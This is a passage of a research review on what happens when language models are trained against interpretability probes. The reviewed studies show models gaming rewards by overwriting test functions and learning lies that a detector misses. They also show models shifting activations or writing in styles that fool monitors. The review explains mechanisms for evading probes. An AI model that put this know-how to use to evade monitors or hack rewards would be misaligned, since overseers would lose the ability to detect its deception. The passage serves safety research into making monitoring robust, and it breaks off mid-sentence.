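Ten perpendicular probes would require a shift of 0.95, but probes for the same property usually overlap. Wehner and Fritz fitted ten toxicity probes to separate samples and found an average cosine similarity of 0.25. If every pair had that similarity, the required shift would be only 0.53, less than twice the shift for a single probe. The direction of this shift is also easy to find, because the gradient of the summed loss points along it as long as all ten probes still contribute to the loss.

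This calculation doesn't apply to the non-linear designs, where the effect of a shift depends on which features are active. The researchers mapped how activations moved only for the linear probe, so training may have evaded the polytope in some other way. In every design, however, the boundary was fixed and the optimiser could differentiate through it.

### Is it enough for evasion to be the harder option?

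Neel Nanda has argued that a probe used in training doesn't have to be unbreakable, because gradient descent tends to find the easiest available solution. If the model can do well on the training task by behaving as the developer wants, the probe only has to be harder to break than that behaviour is to learn. But if breaking the probe is the only way to do well, the probe must withstand whatever pressure the task creates.

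The September 2026 experiment is a good test of this argument because nothing in the loss rewarded harmful answers. The KL penalty applied only to benign exchanges, so the models were free to stop helping with harmful requests. They were also able to learn this, since training against updated probes made both models much less harmful with the same loss and number of steps. Training against frozen probes still failed to meet even Nanda's lower standard, because a common shift in the activations was easier to learn than better behaviour.

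The result is consistent with Nanda's reasoning, but it shows that the developer needs to know which solution training will find first, not only that a good one is available. The developer can't predict this from a probe's accuracy before training. The linear probe and the polytope both distinguished harmful from benign text well at the start, but the model learned to evade both during training.

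Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, an essay from a company that develops interpretability tools, similarly warns that with simple forms of backpropagation through a probe, the probe stops working while the behaviour remains. It recommends methods that avoid "fighting backprop", which means opposing what the training data teaches the model. The frozen-probe result suggests that this principle is also insufficient by itself, because the harmfulness runs still produced evasion even though no training data taught the model to be harmful.

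Wehner and Fritz tested the harder case, in which the training data opposes the probe. They fine-tuned Gemma-3-1B on 10,000 toxic comments, so the ordinary text loss rewarded the model for imitating toxicity while the probe term penalised toxic activations. The model could satisfy both terms by shifting its activations. Without a probe, the share of toxic responses rose from 22% to 38%. With either one frozen probe or ten used in turn, it rose to 35%, only three fewer toxic responses in a test of 100.

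The single training probe's AUROC was 0.942, compared with 0.974 after fine-tuning without a probe penalty. Wehner and Fritz suspect that the probe's scores fell while their order stayed mostly the same. If so, lowering the threshold would restore much of its accuracy. This explanation would fit the shift in the harmfulness experiment, though they did not map the activations.

Putting more weight on the probe did little to reduce toxicity. In a separate set of runs, Wehner and Fritz cycled through ten probes and raised λ from 1 to 1,000. The share of toxic responses was 37% at the lowest setting and 34% at the highest, compared with 40% without a probe. They ran each setting only once, so differences this small could easily be noise.

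## What happens when the model sees only the probe's output as reward?

Using the probe's output only as reward gives more varied results than backpropagating through a frozen probe. It has ruined a model's arithmetic, lowered a probe's reading without improving behaviour, and stopped models from cheating on coding tests. In one study it made models either mostly honest or mostly deceptive, depending on how many lies the detector caught. The outcome depends largely on what else is rewarded and how often the probe misses bad responses.

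### When the probe is the whole reward

Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) used a probe's score as the entire reward in *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, a Stanford student project. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, on Countdown puzzles. A program can check any answer to these puzzles exactly, so they could compare the probe's scores with the answers' actual correctness throughout training.

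The researchers first trained the model for 100 steps with the checker as the reward. They then fitted a linear probe to predict, from the activation at the token that closes the model's reasoning, whether the answer that followed would be correct. Its AUROC was 0.98 on new puzzles. Using the probe to pick the highest-scoring of 16 finished answers raised accuracy from 54.9% to 67.0%.

Yeung and Ramaswamy then replaced the checker with the probe's probability that the answer was correct, and trained for another 100 steps. The two measures agreed for about 30 steps, then diverged.

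| Step | Average probe score | Average checker score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.57 |
| 20 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| 40 | 0.69 | 0.53 |
| 60 | 0.95 | 0.39 |
| 99 | 0.99 | 0.32 |

A second run started from the model before any reinforcement learning. The probe score rose to 0.86 within 20 steps, while the checker's score fell. The project's headline losses of 25 and 22 points mix two measures. When both runs are measured by the accuracy of the model's first answer on new puzzles, the losses are 31 points in the first run (from 55.0% to 23.6%) and 22 in the second (from 29.0% to 7.3%).

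The models had learned to write in the style of a correct solution. Yeung and Ramaswamy counted seven kinds of stock phrase and formatting, such as "step by step" and "verified". In the checker-trained model, 15% of responses contained at least three kinds, and the count correlated with correctness at 0.32. After the second probe-reward run, every response contained at least three, and the correlation was 0.03. When asked to make 62 from 97, 11 and 46, that model opened with "Let me analyze this step by step" and answered (97 − 11) − (46 − 97). This expression uses 97 twice and equals 137.

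This is the reverse of evasion by text, because the probe detects a good property that isn't there. Changes in activations may also have contributed, since the scores came from a copy of the model that the researchers updated to the latest checkpoint each round. They did not separate the effect of these changes from the effect of the text.

Yeung and Ramaswamy describe the model as having "gradient access" to the probe, but this was reward-only pressure.

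They also report that the probe's direction gained causal influence over the model's answers. They added a vector along that direction to the activations and compared the effect on accuracy with that of a random vector. Before the probe-reward training, the difference ranged from −7 to +2 points across three vector sizes. Afterwards it reached +8 points at the middle size, while a different direction that also predicts correctness had almost no effect.

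The evidence for this is weak. At that size, the probe vector raised accuracy only from 23.7% to 25.3%, and most of the gap between the two vectors arose because the random vector lowered accuracy to 17.0%. The test used only about 100 puzzles, and at the largest size the probe vector did worse than the random one.

Keeping the checker in the reward prevented the collapse. When Yeung and Ramaswamy multiplied the probe's score by the checker's, a wrong answer could earn at most 0.1, whatever the probe's score. First-answer accuracy was 61.1%, compared with 58.3% for the checker alone, a difference that could be noise. In another version, they used the probe only to choose which four of eight responses the model learned from, and accuracy was 59.8%.

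### A penalty with no lower limit

In another project from the same Stanford course, a student trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 1,000 multiple-choice questions in which the user claims to believe a wrong answer. The probe was a direction at layer 20, computed as the average activation under prompts that encourage sycophancy minus the average under prompts that discourage it. The reward was 1 for a correct answer, minus a judge model's rating of how much the response deferred to the user (scaled from 0 to 1), minus the probe's reading in standard deviations.

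After 200 steps, the probe's reading on new questions had fallen by about 1.2 standard deviations. The judge's rating had fallen by only 1.7 points out of 100, which is not statistically significant. Two runs with the judge's penalty but no probe penalty had lowered the rating by 4.4 and 7.5 points. Adding the probe seems to have made the training less effective, although the student ran the combined version only once.

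The scale of the penalty probably explains much of this. The other two reward terms have limits, but the probe's reading can keep falling. Each further drop of one standard deviation raised the reward as much as cutting the judge's rating from 100 to 0.

The student used frozen-copy scoring, as Prasad and colleagues did. The probe's score on the trained model's responses fell by 2.76 units when measured on the trained model's activations and by 2.01 when measured on the original model's. Most of the drop therefore came from new text, and about 27% came from changed activations. Frozen-copy scoring does not reward changes in activations, so they were presumably a side effect of learning to write differently.

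### Cheating on coding tests

The most useful experiments for developers involve *reward hacking*, earning reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. *Steering RL Training* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2025) set up a coding environment with such a flaw. Qwen3-4B earned 3 points for code that passed all the tests and 0.5 for correct formatting, but it could overwrite the function that ran the tests. Without a monitor, the model learned to do this in every run within about 100 steps, and after 200 steps the models cheated on 79% of test problems.

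The researchers fitted a linear probe to examples of this and similar hacks, and its AUROC was 0.99. During training, they subtracted 3 points from the reward for any response the probe flagged. The model didn't learn to hack in any of the three runs, and no run produced more than three hacked responses out of roughly 51,000. The probe classified only 80% of responses correctly during training, yet it prevented hacking better than a simulated monitor with 90% accuracy. With that monitor, the model learned to hack in one in three runs.

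The signs of probe evasion came from a different method, *screening*, which discards flagged responses instead of penalising them. One of the three screening runs learned to hack. In that run, the probe's accuracy fell sharply and screening removed more than half of the responses, so the hacks that got through dominated each update. A language model that compared the responses found more code comments, including inaccurate ones, late in the run and among the hacks that the probe missed. The researchers call this observation speculative.

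In their larger follow-up, *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026), Wong, Engels and Nanda ran each setup ten times for 400 steps and got less encouraging results. They trained their standard probe on examples of deception and sycophancy in other tasks, not on hacked code. On code, it had an AUROC of 0.84 and caught 51% of hacks, with false alarms on about 10% of other responses. In most runs with this probe's penalty, the model still learned to hack, and the models ended up slightly worse at coding than before training.

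Wong and colleagues also ran the probe on the original model, which let them distinguish evasion through changes in the text from evasion through changes in the activations. The model changed its text first. Its activations shifted only after hacking had become common, and the shift eventually lowered the probe's score on the same text by an average of 0.24, on a scale from 0 to 1. They cite Gupta and Jenner's *RL-Obfuscation* (2025) as earlier evidence that activations can shift when a probe supplies most of the reward.

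They also fitted a probe to hacked code from three earlier runs that had no monitor. A penalty based on this probe suppressed hacking in repeats of those three runs and in seven new runs that differed mainly in the order of the training problems. But in the seven new runs, the probe's score on the same text fell by 0.32, so the probe became less reliable as a monitor.

The disagreement between the two studies seems to come more from the probe's training data than from the follow-up's extra 200 steps. The follow-up trained for twice as long, but the probe fitted to real hacks still suppressed hacking throughout. The success in *Steering RL Training* does not show that its probe stayed accurate, because a model can stop hacking while its activations shift.

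### When honest work pays better

A model may keep hacking under a penalty simply because hacking still pays, even if it never learns to evade the probe. The coding reward makes this easy to calculate. Let r be the share of hacks that the monitor flags, f the share of honest attempts that it flags by mistake, and p the share of problems that the model can solve. A successful hack earns 3.5 points and a flag costs 3, so the average rewards are

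hacking: 3.5 − 3r

honest attempts: 0.5 + 3p − 3f

Honest work pays better when

p > 1 − (r − f)

If a monitor catches 90% of hacks (r = 0.9) and wrongly flags 10% of honest attempts (f = 0.1), the model must be able to solve more than 20% of the problems for honest attempts to earn more reward than hacks. Qwen3-4B started at about 20%, the break-even point. The probe fitted to other tasks caught 51% of hacks and wrongly flagged 10% of honest attempts, which raises the threshold to 59%. The probe fitted to real hacks caught about 92% and wrongly flagged about 5%, which lowers it to 13%.

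The formula compares only average rewards, so it does not show whether the model will discover the behaviour with the higher reward. For a simulated monitor with 70% accuracy, the break-even point is 60%, but hacking did not become widespread in any of the three runs in *Steering RL Training* that used a penalty from such a monitor.

A model can also learn which kinds of hack a real probe misses, which it can't do when the errors are random. Wong and colleagues found that simulated monitors with random errors and 70% or 90% accuracy suppressed hacking at least as well as real monitors of similar or higher accuracy.

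Easier problems make honest work more rewarding, and they reduce hacking. Without a monitor, all runs on the standard problems learned to hack, compared with 60% of runs on an easier set where the model started with a 49% success rate. Extending the runs on easy problems from 400 to 800 steps changed little, so the easier problems were probably not just delaying hacking.

Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, tested more directly how much honest reward matters. They trained two models with 3 to 4 billion parameters in a similar coding environment and limited how many correct responses could contribute to each update. The models turned to successful hacking sooner when the limit was lower. With easier problems and no limit, Phi-4-mini kept solving problems honestly, while Llama-3.2-3B solved fewer and still turned to hacking.

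They also used a probe to reduce the reward for hacking. They derived its direction from 60 pairs of sentences about taking shortcuts. None of the sentences were about code, but the probe separated hacks from other responses with an AUROC of 0.97. In the best version, any response with a probe score above its group's average lost its entire reward or received a negative one. The share of hacked responses fell from 99.9% to 24.9% for Phi and from 78.9% to 15.1% for Llama.

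This was a substantial but incomplete success, and a penalty from an external judge model did nearly as well, at 31.6% and 23.6%. Wu and Tang found that the shortcut direction stayed stable during reinforcement learning, but they checked this only in models trained without the probe penalty, so it is unclear whether the remaining hacks evaded the probe. The paper also describes reading the score at the last token of the prompt. That activation would be identical for every response to the same prompt, so the score was presumably read from the responses.

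Wong and colleagues found that penalties that made up more of the reward suppressed hacking better but also shifted the activations further. With a graded penalty at twice the usual weight, 40% of runs ended with models that almost always answered incorrectly. Screening with a probe avoided the shift in activations, but some models still learned hacks that the probe missed.

The same ideas were also tried on two other tasks, where the probes were much weaker. The standard probe penalty did not reduce sycophancy in medical advice or invented facts in biographies. A lower threshold, easier problems and screening reduced medical sycophancy to the level of a model trained without the flawed reward, but in a test at that threshold, the probe flagged 48% of acceptable responses. The same changes reduced the rate of heavily invented biographies by only 9 percentage points.

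### Lie detectors that influence preference labels

A probe can also influence training indirectly, by helping people decide which of two responses is better. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) studied this use with 65,000 examples, each with a truthful answer and a lie. In one example, a finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened with a company's app, which recently recommended unsuitable content to children.

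The simulated labellers preferred lies unless the detector flagged them. An undetected lie was worth 2 points, a truthful answer 1, and a detected lie −1. These values determined how often the labellers chose each answer in a comparison. For GRPO, the researchers trained a reward model on the labelled comparisons and used its scores to train the language model. For DPO, they trained the language model directly on the labelled pairs.

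The detector was a linear probe on Llama 3.1 8B with an AUROC of 0.99. It read only the original model's activations on answers written in advance, so the reward could encourage the trained model to evade the probe only through the text it wrote.

Under GRPO, how often the trained model lied depended on the share of lies the detector caught during labelling. With a detector that caught 95% of lies, the model lied in 8% of its responses. With one that caught 57%, it lied in 93%, and nearly all of those lies scored below the detector's threshold. Most models became overwhelmingly deceptive once the detection rate fell below about 70%.

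The values show that these models had learned which lies would pass. If a model lies without regard to the detector, and the detector catches a share t of its lies, the average value of a lie is

2(1 − t) − t = 2 − 3t

The expected reward for lying is lower than the 1 point for honesty whenever the detection rate t is above one third. A model that could not tell detectable lies from undetectable ones should therefore have become honest at a detection rate of 57%. Instead, GRPO sampled several answers to each question and reinforced those that resembled undetected lies.

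A high detection rate helped partly because it left few undetected lies in the data, so the reward model had less opportunity to learn what those lies had in common. When Cundy and Gleave used a stronger reward model that had access to the exact values, the detector had to catch more lies before training produced an honest model, so detectors may need to improve as reward models do.

The KL penalty mattered most for the weaker detectors. At a detection rate of about 68%, the model told undetected lies in roughly 90% of responses when the coefficient was below 0.05, while larger coefficients brought lying down towards zero. At a detection rate of about 91%, the coefficient made much less difference. The penalty helped because it kept the model close to a fairly honest starting point, so it would not help in this way if the model already lied often.

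DPO was much safer than GRPO in this experiment. DPO models lied in fewer than 25% of responses at realistic detection rates, and the strength of the KL penalty made little difference. GRPO is *on-policy*, meaning that it learns from the model's own attempts. DPO is *off-policy* and learns from responses that the current model did not write, so the model cannot try new wordings and find out which ones get more reward. This also limits how well DPO can learn useful behaviour.

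### Comparing the experiments

The table compares the main setups. For the coding experiments, the best-paid behaviour follows from the break-even formula.

| Setup | Best-paid behaviour | Probe's AUROC before training | Length of training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, probe as the whole reward | Answers that look correct | 0.98 | 100 steps | Accuracy fell by 22 to 31 points |
| Countdown, probe multiplied by checker | Correct answers | 0.98 | 100 steps | No collapse |
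| Sycophancy, penalty with no lower limit | Ever lower readings | Not measured | 200 steps | Reading fell, judge's rating barely changed |
| Code, probe fitted to hacks, 2025 | Probably honest attempts | 0.99 | 200 steps | No hacking in three runs |
| Code, probe fitted to hacks, 2026 | Honest attempts | 0.98 | 400 steps | Little hacking, but activations shifted in new runs |
| Code, probe fitted to other tasks | Hacking | 0.84 | 400 steps | Most of ten runs hacked |
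| Lie detector with GRPO | Undetected lies | 0.99 | 150,000 responses | From 8% to over 90% lies, depending on the detection rate |

In every setup, the model could earn a high reward by responding honestly, at least on questions it could answer. The important difference was whether a bad response could earn as much. In Countdown, the probe gave high scores to correct answers, but also to wrong answers written in a style that scored well, and that style was easier to learn than finding correct answers. Multiplying the probe's score by the checker's score stopped wrong answers from earning a high reward.

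Probes with an AUROC of 0.98 or 0.99 before training produced both the best and the worst results, so high initial accuracy did not guarantee success. AUROC measures performance on the test examples, whereas reinforcement learning searches for responses that the probe gets wrong. Even the detection rate at the chosen threshold can fall once the model changes what it writes.

The length of training cannot explain the differences either, because the Countdown models started to fail within 40 steps while some coding models stayed honest for 400. But a short run without evasion is weak evidence of safety. The first Countdown run looked fine at step 20, so a developer who stopped there would have missed the collapse.

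The two student projects deserve less weight than the larger studies because their probe-reward results come from very few runs, on one task each. Yeung and Ramaswamy also tested the probe as a reward only on the 0.5-billion-parameter model. The projects show that these failures can happen without a gradient through the probe, but not how often. The ten-run coding experiments give better evidence on frequency, though all of them used the same 4-billion-parameter model, which answered without writing out its reasoning first.

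It is unclear how the results would change with larger models. Cundy and Gleave found no clear trend when they trained models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. The detector's AUROC rose from 0.981 on the smallest model to 0.995 on one with 70 billion parameters, which should make lies easier to catch. But Cundy and Gleave also expect larger models to need fewer examples of undetected lies to learn what those lies have in common.

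## Why does evasion appear when the model gets no gradient from the probe?

A policy gradient has no term for lowering the probe's score on fixed text, yet some models trained with a probe in the reward still evaded it. One cause is that training reinforces sampled responses that are unwanted but happen to score low on the probe. The other is that the same weights produce both the text and the activations, so training that changes what the model writes can change the probe's scores as a side effect.

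### Selection among sampled responses

Suppose a model has three possible responses to a prompt. A and B both show the unwanted behaviour and earn a task reward of 1, while S is safe and earns 0. The probe gives A a score of 0.9, B a score of 0.2 and S a score of 0.1, so it catches A and nearly misses B. If the reward is the task reward minus λ times the probe score, the three responses earn

A: 1 − 0.9λ

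B: 1 − 0.2λ

S: −0.1λ

S gives a higher reward than A once λ exceeds 1.25, but it doesn't exceed B's reward until λ passes 10. Between those values, the penalty makes A worse than S, but B still gives the highest reward.

A single GRPO update shows how training reinforces B without a gradient through the probe. Let λ = 2, and suppose the model samples A twice, B once and S once. The rewards are −0.8, −0.8, 0.6 and −0.2, which give advantages of about −0.87, −0.87, +1.57 and +0.17. Training makes B much more likely and S only slightly more likely. This outcome depends on the model sampling B. If the group had contained three copies of A and one S, S would have had an advantage of +1.73.

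### Where selection leads

With a KL penalty of strength β, it is possible to calculate the best policy exactly. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one response to another cannot help. This requires r(y) − β · log(π(y)/π₀(y)) to be the same for every response, where r is the reward including the probe penalty, π₀ is the starting model's probability and π is the new one. Solving for π gives

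π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

*Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) proves that this optimum is unique. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) describes it as the starting policy with each output's probability reweighted exponentially according to its reward.

Suppose A, B and S start with probabilities of 0.70, 0.001 and 0.299. The table shows the optimum for several settings.

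| λ | β | A | B | S | Average probe score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 70% | 0.1% | 29.9% | 0.66 |
| 2 | 0.1 | Under 0.1% | 91% | 9% | 0.19 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 41% | 1% | 58% | 0.43 |
| 5 | 0.1 | About 0% | 33% | 67% | 0.13 |
| 12 | 0.5 | About 0% | 0.2% | 99.8% | 0.10 |

At λ = 2, the unwanted behaviour has risen from 70% to 91% of responses with the weaker KL penalty, and almost all of it is now B. With the stronger penalty, it has fallen to 42%, and the probe still catches most of it. Yet the two metrics a developer would normally watch both look better with the weaker penalty. The average probe score is 0.19, compared with 0.43 with the stronger penalty, and the average task reward is 0.91, compared with 0.42.

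The difference arises because linear differences in reward become exponential differences in probability, as GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) point out in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*. B earns 0.8 more than S at λ = 2. With β = 0.1, this multiplies the ratio of B's probability to S's by e⁸, or about 3,000, which turns odds of 1 to 299 into odds of 10 to 1. With β = 0.5, it multiplies the ratio by only about 5. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly points out that, with rewards of 0 or 1, any advantage in reward outweighs closeness to the starting model when β is small enough.

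The probe penalty itself makes B common. GX-Chen and colleagues note that two responses with equal rewards keep their starting probability ratio, so without a probe penalty A would stay 700 times as likely as B. The penalty makes their rewards differ at any λ above zero.

Raising λ helps in this example only because the probe gives B a slightly higher score than S. If the reward used yes/no verdicts with a threshold of 0.5, neither B nor S would be penalized, and B's reward would exceed S's by 1 however large λ became. Only the KL penalty would then limit B. With A eliminated, B would end at 99% for β = 0.1 and 2% for β = 0.5. If the probe gave B a lower score than S, raising λ would increase B's advantage.

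A large λ also lowers task performance. At λ = 12 the model mostly produces S, which earns no task reward. If a safe response could earn the full task reward, S would score higher than B at any positive λ and would make up more than 99.9% of responses at λ = 2 and β = 0.1. This is why the honest solve rate mattered so much in the coding experiments.

These calculations assume fixed rewards. GRPO rescales rewards within each group, so its actual endpoint will differ somewhat.

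### Rare responses have to turn up first

The formula gives the best policy, but training may not reach it. A response with probability p takes an average of 1/p samples to appear, so B would take about 1,000. A group of eight would contain it less than 1% of the time. *Steering RL Training* sampled roughly 51,000 responses per run. In that many samples, a one-in-1,000 response would appear about 51 times on average, but a one-in-a-million response would have only a 5% chance of appearing.

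Rarity offers much less protection at the optimum. If B started with a probability of one in a million, it would end at about 1% with λ = 2 and β = 0.1, and at 97% if β were halved to 0.05. So a thousandfold difference in starting probability matters less than a factor of two in the KL penalty, provided training runs long enough to find B.

*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) shows that REINFORCE, the basis for GRPO, can take extremely long to get close to the maximum reward. In one constructed case, the best response starts with a probability of at least one in six. REINFORCE first drives that probability close to zero, even though the average reward keeps rising. It then needs a number of steps that grows exponentially in 1/√ε to get within ε of the maximum reward. This happens even with exact gradients, and a KL penalty towards the starting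 model does not prevent it.

Something similar happens with A, B and S. If each response has its own logit, the exact policy gradient for that logit is the response's probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average. At λ = 2, without a KL penalty, the gradient is 0.125 for S and only 0.0012 for B, so S grows first. By the time S reaches 99%, B has fallen from 0.1% to about 0.02%, even though B has the highest reward. A developer who stopped there would have a safe model, but much longer training would eventually produce B.

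Huang and colleagues propose addressing this slowness by periodically resetting the KL penalty's reference model to the latest policy. They cite earlier training methods, including DeepSeek's, that use such resets. When training against a probe, resets may be harmful, because each one lets the policy move further towards higher reward. At λ = 2 and β = 0.5, B's share after each of five successive rounds would be 1%, 6%, 28%, 66% and 91%, if each round reached its optimum. Five such rounds have the same effect as one at β = 0.1. A KL coefficient that looks safe for one round may therefore give little protection over a long run with resets.

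Rare behaviour is easier to reach in real models than in the example because their responses share weights, so reinforcing one response also makes similar ones more likely. Training could make B common by reinforcing a series of related responses, each a little closer to B, even if the model never samples B from its starting distribution.

Experiments on mathematics show that much of what reinforcement learning achieves is selection of this kind. Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, found 29 school-level problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model got wrong before training and right afterwards. When they sampled the original model 64 times on each problem, it solved all 29 at least once. But a single sample from the original model was correct 23.5% of the time on average, so the result doesn't show that training can amplify a one-in-10,000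 response.

### Activations that move as a side effect

Selection can explain evasion without any change in the activations for a given text, but training does change those activations, even when no probe is involved. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) fitted linear probes to two models with about 2 and 7 billion parameters, fine-tuned the models for ordinary purposes such as instruction following, and ran the same probes again. The probes used activations at the last token of a fixed prompt, so the models' outputs could not affect the scores.

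In Duan's tests, AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 43% of cases after fine-tuning with LoRA adapters, and in 54% when the adapters were trained on a model with compressed weights. Compression alone caused a drop that large in only about 2%. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) also reports that fixed probes got worse after fine-tuning for refusals, while compression caused no comparable drop.

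The damage depended on the probe. Probes for private information had a large drop in 57% of Duan's tests, compared with 8% for probes that distinguish safe prompts from unsafe ones that look similar. Fine-tuning on safety examples left the safety probes fairly stable, while fine-tuning to remove personal information did the most damage to the privacy probes. So training a behaviour only sometimes disrupts the probe for that behaviour.

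Probe readings can also drift quickly as the model trains. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), probes fitted to a model still in training fell to near chance within 1,500 further steps. Undoing a rotation of the activations recovered about half of the lost performance, and recovering all of it required a more general transformation. A reward based on text alone does not train the model to keep its activations aligned with an old probe.

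These examples do not show how much drift to expect from reinforcement learning, which seems to change a model less than supervised fine-tuning (training on example responses). *RL's Razor* (2025) compared how models represented random Wikipedia paragraphs before and after learning a new task. Similarity to the original was 0.94 after reinforcement learning and 0.56 after supervised fine-tuning, on a scale where 1 means identical. *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (Elcock, Shen and colleagues, 2026) trained four models on mathematics and coding. Supervised fine-tuning reduced the distance between the average activations for opposite behaviours, such as refusing and complying, while GRPO largely preserved it. Adding a KL penalty to the supervised training brought the distances back towards their original values.

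This is less reassuring for a frozen probe, because changes that one or both measures don't detect could still defeat it. Rotating all the activations would change neither measure, and shifting them all equally along −w would not change the distance between two averages.

Du and colleagues used a more relevant measure. They tracked activity along a fixed set of directions in activation space, using the same prompts at 13 checkpoints of GRPO training. The changes were small and mostly affected about ten directions. They were larger in late layers, with a maximum of 0.013 at layer 6 and 0.060 at layer 27, so a probe in a middle layer might drift less than one near the output. But this model was learning mathematics, and activity changed most along directions related to formatting and the layout of reasoning steps. A model that learns to misbehave may change more along the directions that a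 misbehaviour probe reads.

Changed text explains most of the evasion, according to estimates from two very different setups. *RL-Obfuscation* (Gupta and Jenner, 2025) estimated that it explained about 70% of the lost recall, and the estimated share of the drop in the Stanford sycophancy project was similar.

### How drift and selection combine

When the probe reads activations from the model being trained, drift can change which responses training selects. In the earlier example with λ = 2 and β = 0.1, B ends at 91% of responses. If a side effect of training lowers the probe's score on A from 0.9 to 0.4, A's reward rises from −0.8 to 0.2. This is still less than B's 0.6, but A was 700 times as likely as B at the start, so A ends at 92% of responses instead. A monitor with a threshold of 0.5 would flag none of these A responses, because they score 0.4.

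The policy gradient didn't push A's score down, but it reinforced A once the score had fallen, because A's reward had gone up. Common misbehaviour needs only a moderate drop in its readings before training favours it again, whereas rare misbehaviour must first appear in the samples. Frozen-copy scoring breaks this loop but does not address B.

Developers can also select for evasion when they choose which trained model to keep. Suppose they train ten models with different random seeds and keep the one with the highest reward, including the probe penalty. This compares sets of weights, as evolution strategies do, so it can favour a model whose activations happen to have drifted towards what the probe classifies as harmless. Choosing among checkpoints of a single run has the same problem. Selection among only ten candidates is weak, but it adds to any effect of the training itself.

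### Would longer training reach the same end?

In 2026, contributors to an AI safety forum debated how much protection the missing gradient gives. One sceptic argued that moving a probe from the loss to the reward replaces one optimiser with a slower one. Because reinforcement learning exists to optimise things that have no usable gradient, enough training should still produce a model that lies without setting off the probe. The sceptic added that slower training also takes longer to remove the lies the probe does catch, which gives the model more time to explore.

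An opponent replied that the reward acts on the policy and affects the internal representations only indirectly, which leads to different kinds of failure. The sceptic answered that the policy is the network, including its activations. The opponent then pointed to rotations that change the activations without changing the policy.

The two-term gradient supports the opponent's claim that policy gradient is not a slow version of backpropagation through the probe. Under policy gradient, the slope for a weight that affects only the readings is zero throughout training. The two methods can also end at different solutions, because policy gradient can settle where the text term vanishes even if the activation term would still push the readings lower. The usual convergence guarantees for reinforcement learning also assume that a given response always earns the same reward, which isn't true if the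 probe reads activations that drift.

The sceptic is right about behaviour, however. B takes over even when the activation term contributes nothing, and a developer who relies on the probe may be no better off if the model evades it through text. Indirect effects can also be large, as Duan's results show for models that no one trained against a probe.

The claim about longer training is harder to judge. The sceptic imagined a probe that left only one undetected lie in every 10,000 sampled responses, and argued that reinforcement learning would still find such lies, since trained models can make mathematical discoveries that their untrained versions would not make in 10,000 attempts. A run of 51,000 responses would contain about five of these lies, so training could start to reinforce them. Whether they come to dominate depends on how much more reward they get than honest answers and on the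 KL penalty. Huang and colleagues constructed a case in which the wait is exponentially long, but it is a worst case, and their reference resets are designed to shorten the wait.

The sceptic also predicted that the activations would become more deceptive later in training, but the evidence on timing is mixed. Du and colleagues found that about 86% of the strengthening of the affected directions took place in the first 50 steps, which suggests that drift can level off early. Wong and colleagues found that the shift came late, after the model had already changed its text. Neither result rules out further drift in runs many times longer, especially if the model keeps learning new behaviour.

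## Which route defeats the probe sooner?

Backpropagating through a frozen probe probably defeats it sooner than using its score as a reward, whether one counts training steps or sampled responses. But the evidence comes from separate experiments with different models, tasks and probes, and none described so far compares the two routes under matched conditions. Wong and colleagues cite one other study that used both routes, so a closer comparison may exist.

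### What "sooner" can mean

The number of responses the probe has scored is a better measure of how quickly a route defeats it than the number of update steps, because one experiment may use 16 responses per step and another 256. It also roughly indicates compute when responses are similar in length, because both routes generate text and then backpropagate through the model.

Distance from the starting model is a less neutral measure, because the result depends on how distance is defined. Rotating the activations can lower the probe's score without changing any output, so the gradient route could defeat the probe at a KL divergence of zero. If distance means how far the activations for a given text have moved, a model could defeat the probe at a distance of zero by changing only what it writes.

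Reinforcement learning without a probe in the reward can leave activations almost unchanged. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) compared four models with versions trained by reinforcement learning alone. On XSTest, a set of safety test prompts, the relative distance between their activations was only 0.6% to 1.8%, and the AUROC of a probe fitted to the original model changed by at most 0.002. By comparison, the shift in the earlier worked example of a frozen probe was about 30% of an activation's length. The paper warns that testing a probe on models that have barely changed can't establish whether it would still work after a larger change, and that results from these four models don't support conclusions about reinforcement learning in general.

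None of these measures includes behaviour. If one method defeats the probe after 100 responses and another after 10,000, the slower method is better only if the model's behaviour improves more in the meantime.

### How much information each route supplies

In theory, the gradient should defeat the probe sooner because it carries far more information per response than the reward does. *LoRA Without Regret*, an article by the AI company Thinking Machines about training with small adapters, makes a general version of this argument. In supervised learning, the information in an example grows with its number of tokens. Policy gradient methods learn from the advantage, which provides a roughly constant number of bits however long the response is. If responses contain thousands of tokens, reinforcement learning gets about 1,000 times less information per token than supervised learning.

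The article gives an example with 10,000 mathematics problems and 32 answers to each. At one bit per answer, the whole run provides 320,000 bits of information. The smallest possible LoRA adapter for Llama 3.1 8B has 3 million parameters, which is more than enough to store that information, and in the experiments such adapters learned as well as full training did.

The same reasoning applies to a probe's yes/no verdicts. If the probe fires on a share p of responses, the average information in a verdict is

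−p · log₂ p − (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p)

If the reward depends only on whether the probe fires, its entropy is 1 bit per sample when the probe fires half the time, 0.47 bits at 10% and 0.08 bits at 1%. The reward therefore becomes less informative as the model gets better at avoiding the probe.

The gradient through a probe gives a direction for every activation. For a linear probe, that direction comes from the weight vector w. If activations have 4,096 dimensions, a single token is enough to supply all 4,096 weights, which take up 65,536 bits at 16 bits each. The first 200 steps of Wong and colleagues' coding runs produced 51,200 responses, whose verdicts could convey at most one bit each, or 51,200 bits in total.

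Recovering w from scores alone would take many measurements. Suppose an algorithm could nudge an activation in n random directions and see only how much the score changed each time. The natural estimate of w adds up the directions, each weighted by the change it caused. In d dimensions, the cosine similarity between this estimate and w is about

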